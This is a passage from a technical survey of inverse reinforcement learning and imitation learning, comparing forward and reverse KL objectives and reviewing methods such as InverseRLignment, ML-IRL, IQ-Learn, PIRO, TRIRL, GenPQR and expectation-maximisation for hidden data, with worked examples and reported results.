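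Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, report a recent result that cloning's guarantees need not worsen with length if training minimises the loss exactly. Training a neural network can't guarantee exact minimisation, and they know of no study of how the remaining errors affect performance. Minimising reverse KL requires new responses from the learner and the demonstrator's probability for each one. A teacher model can supply those probabilities but a human writer can't, so human demonstrations require a classifier instead.

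Forward KL has a clear advantage when the learner hardly ever produces the demonstrated behaviour. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives this from the gradient with respect to a token's logit, the number the model turns into a probability. The reverse-KL gradient is proportional to the learner's probability for the token. If a teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the learner gives one of them 0.0001, the gradient on that token has a size of 0.5 for forward KL but only 0.0009 for reverse KL.

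*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows the effect in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on news it had not seen. The model answered 38 per cent of questions correctly with forward KL and 11 per cent with reverse KL. On tool use, which the model could already partly do, the gap was smaller, at 66.3 against 55.7 per cent.

Results for mathematics are mixed. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the answers it gives when it has a strategy to follow. Forward KL averaged 52.1 per cent on four benchmarks, and reverse KL averaged 50.9 per cent. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found reverse KL better and suggests that forward KL keeps answers more varied than is useful. However, that paper uses the divergence to limit how far the model moves from a reference model, not to fit it to demonstrations.

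### Alignment from Demonstrations

The usual way to improve on supervised fine-tuning is to train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, replace the pairs with demonstrations. They start from reverse KL, for which the reward is a classifier's log-odds that a response is a demonstration. They train the classifier only once to avoid the extra computation and instability of adversarial training.

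Sun and van der Schaar used demonstrations from GPT-4 to train a much smaller model. A classifier trained to tell the two models' responses apart can succeed by recognising GPT-4's vocabulary and formatting, which have little to do with quality. They therefore fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations first, then trained the classifier to distinguish its responses after fine-tuning from its responses before. Both sets share the small model's style, so more of the remaining difference should come from what it learned from the demonstrations.

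An ideal classifier of this kind outputs ln(π_tuned/π_initial), which one could also compute directly from the two models. By itself, this reward only measures what fine-tuning has already changed. Sampling several responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward gives an improvement by extrapolating that change.

The experiments tested the method on prompts from Anthropic's data on harmless and helpful answers, using GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. GPT-4 judged the selected responses.

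| Comparison | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, against fine-tuning alone | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless, against a preference reward model | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful, against fine-tuning alone | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful, against a preference reward model | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The learned reward roughly matched a preference reward model without using any preference labels. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may favour a reward that selects for the effects of GPT-4's examples. On a separate public reward model, the harmless responses scored 2.33 when the method chose from 50 candidates, compared with 1.79 for fine-tuning alone and 1.70 for the demonstrations.

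Sun and van der Schaar suggest that fine-tuning alone worked well for harmlessness because there are few ways to refuse, whereas helpful answers vary more and forward KL spreads the model's probability too thinly over them. But the two tasks used different base models, so the experiment does not isolate this cause.

### Dynamic reward scaling

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) use both directions of KL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, published at ICLR 2026. They took 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories, such as insults and privacy violations, and had a language model write a short chain of reasoning and a refusal for each request. They then fitted a reward for each category by maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL, using an existing model as the reference distribution.

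They next trained the language model on these rewards with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, which amounts to minimising reverse KL from the trajectory model. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each request and scores each one relative to the group's average. Dynamic scaling multiplies these relative scores by a weight with two factors. The first is larger the more the model's response differs from the demonstrated refusal, as measured by a text encoder. The second compares the average reward gap between refusals and model responses when outliers are included with the average when they are excluded.

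Cheng and colleagues explain the weight inconsistently, saying in one place that a large value marks an easy request and in another that it emphasises hard ones. In their formula, the text factor grows with distance from the demonstration. If text similarity lies between 0 and 1, this factor ranges only from about 0.68 to 1.46.

StrongReject measures resistance to prompts designed to bypass safety training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

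| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject | Qwen-2-7B, StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 0.381 | 85.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.470 | 0.495 | 72.0% |
| GRPO, standard reward | 0.811 | 0.516 | 82.4% |
| GRPO, inferred rewards | 0.892 | 0.596 | 87.1% |
| GRPO, inferred rewards and scaling | 0.936 | 0.880 | 88.1% |

The inferred rewards added about 0.08 on both models. Scaling added 0.04 on Llama and 0.28 on Qwen, a surprisingly large difference for such a narrow range of weights. The standard methods also trained on other data, so part of the 0.08 may come from the new refusals. Using one reward model for all seven categories gave 0.918 on Llama and took about 100 hours of GPU time instead of 120.

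The inferred rewards were higher for the demonstrated refusal than for the model's response in 91.1 per cent of pairs. But every demonstration is a refusal, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about which requests the model should answer.

### Which divergence to use

| Situation | Divergence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model can nearly reproduce the demonstrations | Forward KL over trajectories | Other choices give almost the same reward, and maximum likelihood needs no classifier |
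| Recordings only, with no simulator and no demonstrator to ask | Forward KL over actions | It needs no samples from the learner, but it yields a policy and no reward |
| Few demonstrations, but the learner can practise | Any f-divergence over state-action pairs or states | Matching visited states corrects errors that cloning lets accumulate |
| Demonstrators have conflicting habits, the policy is too simple to copy them all, and one is enough | Reverse KL | It stays close to one habit instead of averaging them |
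| Demonstrators have conflicting habits and the aim is to learn what they want | Forward KL with a more flexible reward | Reverse KL can make a common habit look very costly |
| The learner almost never produces the demonstrated behaviour | Forward KL | The reverse-KL gradient nearly vanishes |
| Nobody recorded the actions, or the demonstrator has a different body | Any f-divergence over states or shared observations | It compares only what both can produce |
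| The target is a hand-written score for each state | Reverse KL over states | The target's unknown constant cancels |

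## Learning reward and policy together without adversarial training

The objective for fitting a reward by forward KL over trajectories contains ln Z(θ). In the causal model, a soft value replaces this constant, and a little reinforcement learning after each change to the reward can keep that value roughly up to date. Methods that use this approach improve a reward and a policy together. They train no classifier against the policy, so they avoid the main source of instability in adversarial training.

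### A soft value in place of the constant

A soft-optimal agent takes action a in state s with log-probability Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q with the soft Bellman equation gives

ln π_θ(a|s) = r_θ(s,a) + γ E[V_θ(s′)] − V_θ(s)

Now add this up along a demonstration, multiplying step t by γᵗ. Each later state's soft value enters twice, once with a plus sign as the expected future of one step and once with a minus sign as the start of the next. On average the two cancel, which leaves only the starting state:

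E_data[Σ γᵗ ln π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)] = E_data[Σ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

The left-hand side is the discounted log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. It omits the log-probabilities of the transitions, which do not depend on θ.

The earlier gamble, with a safe payment of 1 and a bet that pays 2 or 0, shows what "on average" means here. Its soft value is 1.693, and a player who bets half the time earns 1 on average, so the right-hand side is 1 − 1.693 = −0.693. This equals ln ½, the log-probability of either choice. For a single won bet, the same calculation gives 2 − 1.693 = 0.307, which cannot be a log-probability because it is positive. The errors cancel only if wins and losses occur in their true proportions.

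The soft value is also the highest attainable sum of reward and entropy, so the objective is

ℓ(θ) = E_data[R_θ] − max over π of (E_π[R_θ] + H(π))

At the best policy, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the objective being maximised. The gradient therefore includes only the direct effect of θ on the reward, and equals E_data[∇R_θ] − E_πθ[∇R_θ], where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy. Computing it requires trajectories from π_θ, or from a policy close to it, but doesn't require differentiating the solution of the reinforcement learning problem with respect to θ.

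### One policy step per reward step

How close the policy must be is the question that Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, answer. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, has no inner loop. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy whose action probabilities are proportional to exp Q.
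3. Take one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy.
4. Move θ by a step size α times the difference between their discounted reward gradients.

In a one-off choice, step 2 finds the soft-optimal policy at once, because Q is just the reward. In longer tasks, Q also includes the value of later states, where the old policy may act badly, so some error remains. For a fixed reward, each policy step multiplies the bound on this error by γ. Halving the bound takes about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. Every change to the reward adds new error, so the policy stays close to soft-optimal only if the reward changes slowly.

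The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state under any policy and that the effect of its starting state fades at a geometric rate. It also assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ, and that step 1 is exact. If the algorithm runs for K iterations with α proportional to 1/√K, the average error in the log-policy and the average squared gradient of ℓ both shrink in proportion to 1/√K. Halving the typical size of the gradient therefore takes about 16 times as many iterations. The proof guarantees convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, which is again the global optimum if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

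The constants in the proof's bounds can be large. If each action's reward changes by at most 0.001 per iteration, the bounds allow the error in Q to settle at up to 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and up to 20 when γ = 0.99. The experiments also depart from the proof's assumptions. The reward networks use ReLU units, whose gradients are discontinuous, and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, trains the policy for ten episodes between reward updates.

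Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots with a single demonstration. On Ant it scored 4,984, compared with 4,572 for f-IRL, 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the demonstrator. On Hopper, its lead over f-IRL was much smaller than the variation between runs. They then used the learned rewards to train policies for the ant with two disabled legs. The policy trained on ML-IRL's state-only reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL and 320 for the true reward.

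IQ-Learn's reward scored only −1 in the same test.

### IQ-Learn and the reward inside a Q-function

A soft Q-function already determines a policy, since π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). It also determines a reward, because the soft Bellman equation can be solved for r:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a)

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use this to learn one function instead of two. Up to scaling, they maximise

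E_data[Σ γᵗ φ(r_Q(sₜ,aₜ))] − E[V(s₀)], with φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) in their main version

Without the squared term, this is the likelihood above with the reward written in terms of Q. The squared term discourages large rewards, and α sets how strongly. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q, but this no longer holds for the parameters when Q is a neural network. In continuous action spaces, the sum in V becomes an integral that is hard to compute, so they train a separate policy to approximate the one that Q implies.

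The method can also learn from recordings alone. The objective then reduces to the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is ln π(a|s), minus the penalty on squared rewards. This is behavioural cloning with an added penalty, through which the objective depends on the dynamics.

With one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid, close to the demonstrator's 5,313 and far above GAIL's 233. On Hopper, its recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. However, Zeng and colleagues found its training unstable. They could not match its published scores on two of their five tasks, so they used the published scores for those tasks.

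The reward depends on the dynamics. For example, at the junction from the section on classifiers, a left turn leads to a shop worth 2 and a right turn to a dead end worth 0. We can infer the difference between Q(left) and Q(right) from the driver's choices, but not the value of being at the shop, because the driver has no choice to make there. The squared penalty splits the reward evenly between turning left and arriving at the shop, since two small rewards incur a smaller penalty than one large one. If roadworks then swap the destinations, turning left earns the half for turning left, and turning right earns the half for arriving at the shop. The two turns are worth the same, so the driver turns left half the time, even though the shop is now on the right.

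Garg and colleagues also give a formula for single transitions, r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), which avoids averaging over next states but transfers even less well. Along any route through the altered town, the V terms cancel and leave the Q-value from the original town, so the driver keeps turning left as often as before. Garg and colleagues list this dependence on the original environment as a limitation and suggest fitting a separate reward model to the Q-function afterwards.

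### Limiting each change to the reward

ML-IRL learns an explicit reward, but a single update can still lower the likelihood. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, set out to prevent this. They hold the old policy fixed while choosing the new reward, which gives a simpler objective:

ℓ_old(θ) = E_data[R_θ] − E_πold[R_θ] − H(π_old)

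At the old reward, this function and its gradient match those of the true likelihood. Elsewhere it overestimates the likelihood, because the old policy is no longer optimal for the new reward and so understates the soft value. In the three-route example, starting from θ = 0 and a driver who picks routes uniformly, the function and the true likelihood compare as follows.

| θ | ℓ_old(θ) | True ℓ(θ) |
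|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| 0.5 | −0.849 | −0.930 |
| 1 | −0.599 | −0.908 |
| 2 | −0.099 | −1.143 |

The approximation keeps rising, but a step all the way to θ = 2 would leave the true likelihood lower than at the start. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the error. If ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, then

ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − Cε

C = 2|A|/(1−γ)² + [(5−γ)|A|R + (2+γ−γ²)|A| ln|A|]/(1−γ)⁴

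where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward allowed. The right-hand side of the inequality equals the true likelihood at the old reward. A new reward that maximises it can therefore never have a lower likelihood than the old one. The argument assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the old reward before each update.

The bound is too loose to use. Changing every reward by at most ε can raise ℓ_old by at most 2ε/(1−γ), since the discounted visits of the demonstrator and of the policy each sum to 1/(1−γ). C is always larger than 2/(1−γ), so the penalty outweighs any gain and the maximum is at the old reward. With four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the greatest possible gain is 200ε and the penalty is about 2.7 billion times ε. Followed exactly, the procedure never changes the reward, so it meets its guarantee only trivially. A small enough step along the gradient does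 raise the likelihood, but the theorem does not provide a usable step size.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large. Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces it with an adjustable coefficient μ and measures the change in reward by the square root of the summed squared differences over sampled state-action pairs. PIRO increases μ when the change overshoots a target and decreases it when the change falls well short. In each round, it runs soft actor-critic for a while, then takes several gradient steps on the reward. These changes make the method usable, but the guarantee does not cover PIRO.

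The experiments compared PIRO with 12 other methods on five simulated robots and four harder tasks. Each method got one demonstration per task, except for turning a pen in a robot hand, where it got ten. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 2,801 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 718 |
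| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 3,023 | 4,158 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 3,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | 9,645 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Pen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −752 | 44 |

The comparison with ML-IRL is the most informative, since PIRO adds controlled reward updates to much the same algorithm. PIRO's gain over ML-IRL is modest on the robots that both methods can handle and large in the mazes. Some of the other baselines may have been set up poorly. Chen and colleagues used the same batch sizes and training lengths for all methods, and f-IRL scored only 980 on Ant in their tests, compared with 4,572 in those by Zeng and colleagues. An iteration of PIRO took between 96 and 178 seconds, about the same as ML-IRL, while GAIL took at most 14 seconds.

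The researchers also tested the learned reward under changed dynamics by adding wind to LunarLander, a simulated landing task. New policies trained on that reward generally still landed, with some failures.

### Shrinking the reward step to fit the policy

PIRO needs an optimal policy before it can take a safe reward step. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order with TRIRL, which takes a large reward step, improves the policy only locally, and then computes a smaller reward step for which the improved policy is exactly optimal.

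The aim is to minimise the reverse KL between the state-action visits of the learner and those of the demonstrator, with some weight on entropy. A coefficient β sets the balance. Let D(s,a) = ln[ρ_E(s,a)/ρ(s,a)], where ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and ρ is the learner's. At the solution the reward equals βD, so each update moves the reward part of the way there:

r̃ = (1 − ε) r + ε β D

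Here ε is a step size between 0 and 1. The policy then maximises r̃ plus entropy, subject to a limit on its average KL divergence from the old policy. The policies within this limit form the trust region. The limit's Lagrange multiplier, η, sets the penalty for moving away from the old policy and is higher when the limit is tighter.

With η known, the policy's objective is reward plus entropy minus η times the divergence. Collecting terms and dividing by 1 + η turns this into an ordinary soft-optimal problem with the reward

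r̃/(1+η) + η ln π_old/(1+η)

The old policy was soft-optimal for the old reward r, so ln π_old(a|s) equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). The two V terms are shaping terms, which have no effect on the best policy, and dropping them leaves r. The whole expression then simplifies to

r_new = r + [ε/(1+η)] (βD − r)

This is the original update with step size ε/(1+η) instead of ε. The local policy is the exact solution for r_new, so the next iteration can start from a matching pair of reward and policy.

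One iteration on the three routes shows the size of the correction. The reward starts at zero and the driver chooses uniformly, with β = 10 and ε = 0.4. As in the classifier example, D is 0.588, −0.105 and −1.204. If the trust region allows a divergence of 0.061 from the uniform policy, then η = 7 and the corrected step size is 0.4/8 = 0.05.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | KL(policy ‖ data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
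| Starting policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.241 |
| Provisional reward r̃ | 2.351 | −0.421 | −4.816 | |
| Fully optimal policy for r̃ | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.323 |
| Local policy | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 0.050 |
| Corrected reward r_new | 0.294 | −0.053 | −0.602 | |

A driver who fully maximised r̃ would overshoot and end up further from the demonstrations than at the start. The local policy gets much closer to them. Exponentiating the corrected reward and normalising gives exactly the local policy's probabilities, so the corrected reward and the local policy are consistent.

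Diwan and colleagues conclude that each iteration improves the objective. Their proof shows that the update never points away from the gradient, but the step must also be small enough, as the overshoot in the table shows. The argument also relies on an exact density ratio and an exact solution of the local problem. In practice, a classifier trained on limited samples estimates D, and errors in D carry over directly into the reward. However, there is no need to limit the classifier's accuracy as in GAIL, whose policy learns little from a classifier that is nearly always right. On Ant, TRIRL maintained its performance across widely varying amounts of classifier training, even with a nearly perfect classifier.

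Because each reward is built from the previous one, the current reward depends on every classifier trained so far. TRIRL stores the most recent 80 to 120 and fits a single network to approximate the older ones, whose influence fades exponentially. The best-performing version limits the policy's change in each state separately and uses the largest resulting multiplier as η. This departs from the theory, which limits only the average change. A second version, closer to the theory, fixes η in advance and adds the divergence to the policy's loss.

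The main experiments covered the five standard simulated robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2, and a Unitree G1 humanoid learning to walk and run from human motion capture. Most tasks had 30 demonstrations, and each method ran 20 times per task. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the demonstrator. The table gives the interquartile mean across all tasks, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

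| Method | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| TRIRL, limit in every state | 0.788 |
| TRIRL, fixed η | 0.629 |
| GAIL | 0.330 |
| LSIQ, an extension of IQ-Learn | 0.180 |
| AIRL | 0.169 |
| AMP, a variant of GAIL with a squared loss | 0.117 |
| NEAR, an energy-based method | 0.099 |

TRIRL's score is 2.4 times that of GAIL, the best baseline. GAIL still scored lower when given the same policy optimiser, and so did a version that stored the classifiers without correcting the reward. This suggests that the correction matters. All methods learned a reward for the end of an episode, which removes a bias that had inflated the results of some adversarial methods. The baselines did not include ML-IRL or PIRO, so the experiment does not show which way of controlling the updates works better. TRIRL used 7.6 GB of graphics memory on average, against 1.1 GB for GAIL.

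Diwan and colleagues then froze the rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, first in the same environment and then with altered dynamics. For this they used a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in learned features.

| Task | TRIRL: original policy | Retrained | Altered dynamics | AIRL: original policy | Retrained | Altered dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
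| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah, headwind | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah, Mars gravity | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.10 |

In theory, the original policy is optimal for the final reward, so retraining with that reward should reproduce it. Retraining nearly does so in the maze, but on Ant the score falls from 0.91 to 0.63, so the reward or the retraining falls well short of the theory.

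### Removing the loop

All these methods except IQ-Learn alternate between a reward and a policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids the alternation by starting from ln π(a|s), the reward that fits any demonstrator. Under this reward the soft value is zero in every state. Every other reward that explains the same behaviour adds shaping terms to it:

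r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

for some function c of the state. To select one of them, the analyst supplies a fact about the reward, in the form Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), where μ is a chosen distribution over actions and g a known function. For example, the analyst may know that doing nothing always earns zero. The method, GenPQR, then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, which gives ln π.
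2. Solve Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with the next action a′ drawn from μ.
3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s), summing over actions a′.

The equation in step 2 is linear because μ stays fixed, so ordinary regressions can solve it without any policy improvement. The paper gives error bounds that separate errors in the classifier from errors in Q. It assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator who takes every action with some positive probability. Rare actions need care, since estimating a probability as 0.001 instead of 0.0001 raises ln π by 2.3.

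The result depends heavily on g. At the junction with the shop, suppose the analyst states that turning right and being at either destination earn nothing. The method then assigns a reward of 2 to the left turn, and a planner still turns left after the roadworks. If the analyst instead states that the shop is worth 2, the method assigns zero to both turns, and the planner takes whichever turn leads to the shop. Both rewards fit the recorded behaviour perfectly, so the analyst cannot use the data to correct a false statement about the shop.

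The paper proves that if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so ln π is enough to compare two driving styles in the same town. The normalisation matters when the environment changes or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself. In the experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires one well-observed reference action with a known reward. GenPQR also remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

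*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* works in a similar order for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot hand. It first trains a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. These corrections estimate the slope of ln π with respect to the action. With a uniform reference policy and a noise scale of 1, this slope equals that of the soft Q-function, because ln π = Q − V and V does not depend on the action. The method then fits a Q-function to these slopes and a soft value to that Q-function.

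Slopes leave an unknown offset in every state, which GenPQR removes using g, a supplied fact about the reward. Without such a fact, this method chooses the offsets that keep the squared rewards small, with a value of zero once an episode has ended, and then fits a reward network to the resulting rewards. Leaving out the offsets made the results worse on all the tasks tested. The squared penalty resembles the one in IQ-Learn, which spread the shop's reward over the route leading to it.

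Training each part only once saves time. On a robot-kitchen task, training took 1.9 hours, including the diffusion policy, compared with 3.3 hours for the fastest baseline and 18.4 for ML-IRL. Over six tasks, the method's rewards correlated with the true rewards at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Performance fell when the researchers halved or quartered the number of demonstrations, because the Q-function is reliable only near recorded actions. The researchers only tested policies trained on the recovered rewards in the original environments, where an offset that spreads the reward along the demonstrated route does no harm.

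## Demonstrations with unobserved parts, and uncertainty about the reward

Write x for the part of a trajectory that a recording contains and z for the latent part. The recording's probability under the model is then the total over all full trajectories that match it:

p_θ(x) = Σ p_θ(x,z), summing over z

The observer wants to minimise the forward KL between the recordings and this distribution, and can do so by guessing the missing parts. Let g(z|x) be any distribution over the ways of completing x. Because p_θ(x,z) = p_θ(x) · p_θ(z|x), the logarithm in the KL between the completed data and the full model splits in two:

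KL(p_data(x) g(z|x) ‖ p_θ(x,z)) = KL(p_data(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) + E_data[KL(g(z|x) ‖ p_θ(z|x))]

The left-hand side is the joint KL, the quantity used in Hafner and colleagues' framework. The right-hand side is the sum of the divergence on what the observer can see and the error of the guess. This error is never negative, so the joint KL is an upper bound on the observed divergence. The two are equal when the guess matches the model's own distribution over completions, p_θ(z|x).

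The gradient also changes. The logarithm of p_θ(x) is the logarithm of a sum over completions minus ln Z(θ), and differentiating each part as before gives

∇ℓ(θ) = E_data[ E_completions[∇R_θ(x,z)] ] − E_model[∇R_θ(τ)]

The inner average runs over the completions of each demonstration, weighted by p_θ(z|x), and the last term runs over all trajectories. On a small map, the program can compute both from the forward and backward messages. For the completions, it sets the messages to zero wherever a state contradicts the recording.

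### A sensor that confuses two routes

Suppose a road sensor can identify route 1 in the three-route example but cannot distinguish route 2 from route 3. The data for the ten mornings then show six trips on route 1 and four on either route 2 or route 3.

Expectation-maximisation reduces the joint KL by alternating two steps. The E-step sets the guess about the unobserved parts z to p_θ(z|x) under the current reward. The M-step fits θ to the completed data as if all of it had been observed. Neither step can raise the joint KL, which equals the observed divergence after each E-step. The observed divergence therefore never rises from one round to the next.

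At θ = 0 the model splits the ambiguous trips evenly, which gives the completed data an average length of 1.6. Fitting that average gives θ = 0.640. The joint KL is then 0.024, of which 0.004 is the divergence on the sensor's data and 0.020 is the error of the even split, which the next E-step removes.

| Round | θ | Share of ambiguous trips on route 3 | Average length of completed data |
|---|---|---|---|
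| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 1.600 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.345 | 1.538 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.319 | 1.528 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.315 | 1.526 |
| Limit | 0.782 | 0.314 | 1.526 |

At the limit the model gives route 1 a probability of 0.6, which fits the sensor's data exactly. It assigns 31 per cent of the ambiguous trips to route 3, although the driver took route 3 on only one of the four. The sensor provides no evidence about that split, so the 31 per cent follows entirely from the assumption that each extra unit of length lowers a route's probability by the same factor.

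Even so, the faulty sensor adds little uncertainty here. The complete data gave θ = 0.834 with a standard error of about 0.46, and the faulty sensor raises the standard error to about 0.49. Simpler ways of handling the ambiguous trips give worse estimates. Discarding them leaves only route 1 in the data, so θ grows without limit. Counting each of them as route 2, the more likely of the two, gives θ = 1.06.

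When the reward is a weighted sum, ℓ may no longer be concave if data are missing, because the logarithm of the sum over completions is convex in θ. Expectation-maximisation may then stop at a local maximum, and the θ it finds can depend on the starting point.

### Hidden steps and missing actions

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, applied this procedure to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In one simulation, a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors, some of them hidden by forest. An observer who skips the hidden steps cannot learn the weight of any feature that occurs only under the trees, because the gradient for that weight is zero. With up to 50 recordings of five steps each, skipping the hidden steps left the inverse learning error well above zero, while expectation-maximisation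 reduced it to zero. An older method that also uses only the visible steps did equally well, but it requires the same sectors to be hidden in every recording.

To deal with local maxima, Bogert and colleagues ran the algorithm from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest entropy. Minimising the forward KL would instead mean keeping the result with the highest likelihood, which may be different. High entropy alone does not indicate a good fit, because the log-likelihood at a solution is the average entropy of the completions minus the entropy of the full trajectories.

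Some recordings contain states but no actions, as in a video of someone working. The probability of a step is then a sum over the actions that could have caused it:

p(s′|s) = Σ π_θ(a|s) · P(s′|s,a), summing over a

The transition probabilities are inside this sum, so we can no longer split them off into terms that don't depend on θ, and the observer has to know or learn them.

Suppose a rower chooses at each step whether to row or rest. Rowing moves the boat forward 80 per cent of the time, and the current carries a resting boat forward 10 per cent of the time. If the boat moves forward in 60 per cent of steps, the rower must be rowing in 71 per cent of them, since 0.714 × 0.8 + 0.286 × 0.1 = 0.6. If each step is a separate Boltzmann choice, the reward for rowing exceeds that for resting by ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. An observer who assumed that the rower rowed whenever the boat moved forward and rested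 whenever it did not would infer a difference of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

If rowing and resting moved the boat equally often, we could infer nothing about the rower's choice from the boat's positions. On a road map, however, consecutive positions determine the turn.

Bogert and colleagues' other experiment lies between these extremes. A person sorted 24 balls by colour into two bins, handling the 12 soft clay balls gently. Cameras recorded the hand's movements but not the force of its grip. Gentle handling is slower on average, so the researchers included the duration of the previous action in the state, which gave the algorithm indirect evidence about the grip. A small robot arm then sorted balls using the reward that each method learned from a single demonstration.

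| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Older method for hidden data | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Grip included in the data | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The robot behaved as well as it did when the data included the grip, but the learned reward was different. With the grip recorded, the two types of clay ball had almost equal weights for gentle handling, 0.500 and 0.499. Without it, expectation-maximisation gave them weights of 0.370 and 0.011. The smaller weight was enough to make this arm grip the second type gently, but if an arm dropped gently held balls more often, a planner using this reward might grip that type firmly.

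A sensor can also give wrong readings. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* extends the same alternation to this case by weighting each possible trajectory by the probability that it would have produced the readings. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) instead sums the hidden steps out of the likelihood, adds a prior over rewards, and searches for the most probable reward. The number of ways to fill a gap grows exponentially with its length, but an observer can discard any that do not connect the last visible step before the gap to the first visible step after it.

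### Unknown goals

Sometimes the recording is complete but the observer does not know which of several tasks the demonstrator was doing. If ψ is the task, Bayes' rule gives

p(ψ|τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp(R_ψ(τ) − ln Z(ψ))

where p(ψ) is how common the task is. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, explain why the formula needs ln Z(ψ). Without it, a task that offers high rewards for everything would claim every trajectory.

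Suppose a van is equally likely to be on a sightseeing tour or a delivery, and can take the coast road or the inland road.

| | Coast road | Inland road | ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if sightseeing | 10 | 8 | 10.13 |
| Reward if delivering | 1 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Chance of sightseeing, without Z | > 99.9% | 98.2% | |
| Chance of sightseeing, with Z | 94.9% | 11.1% | |

A van's trip on the inland road has a reward of 8 as a tour and 4 as a delivery, but 8 is poor for a tour and 4 is the best possible for a delivery. Without Z, the observer would compare only these two rewards and conclude that the van is sightseeing. Subtracting ln Z measures the trip's reward under each task relative to the rewards of all possible trips under that task. It also cancels any constant added to all the rewards of one task.

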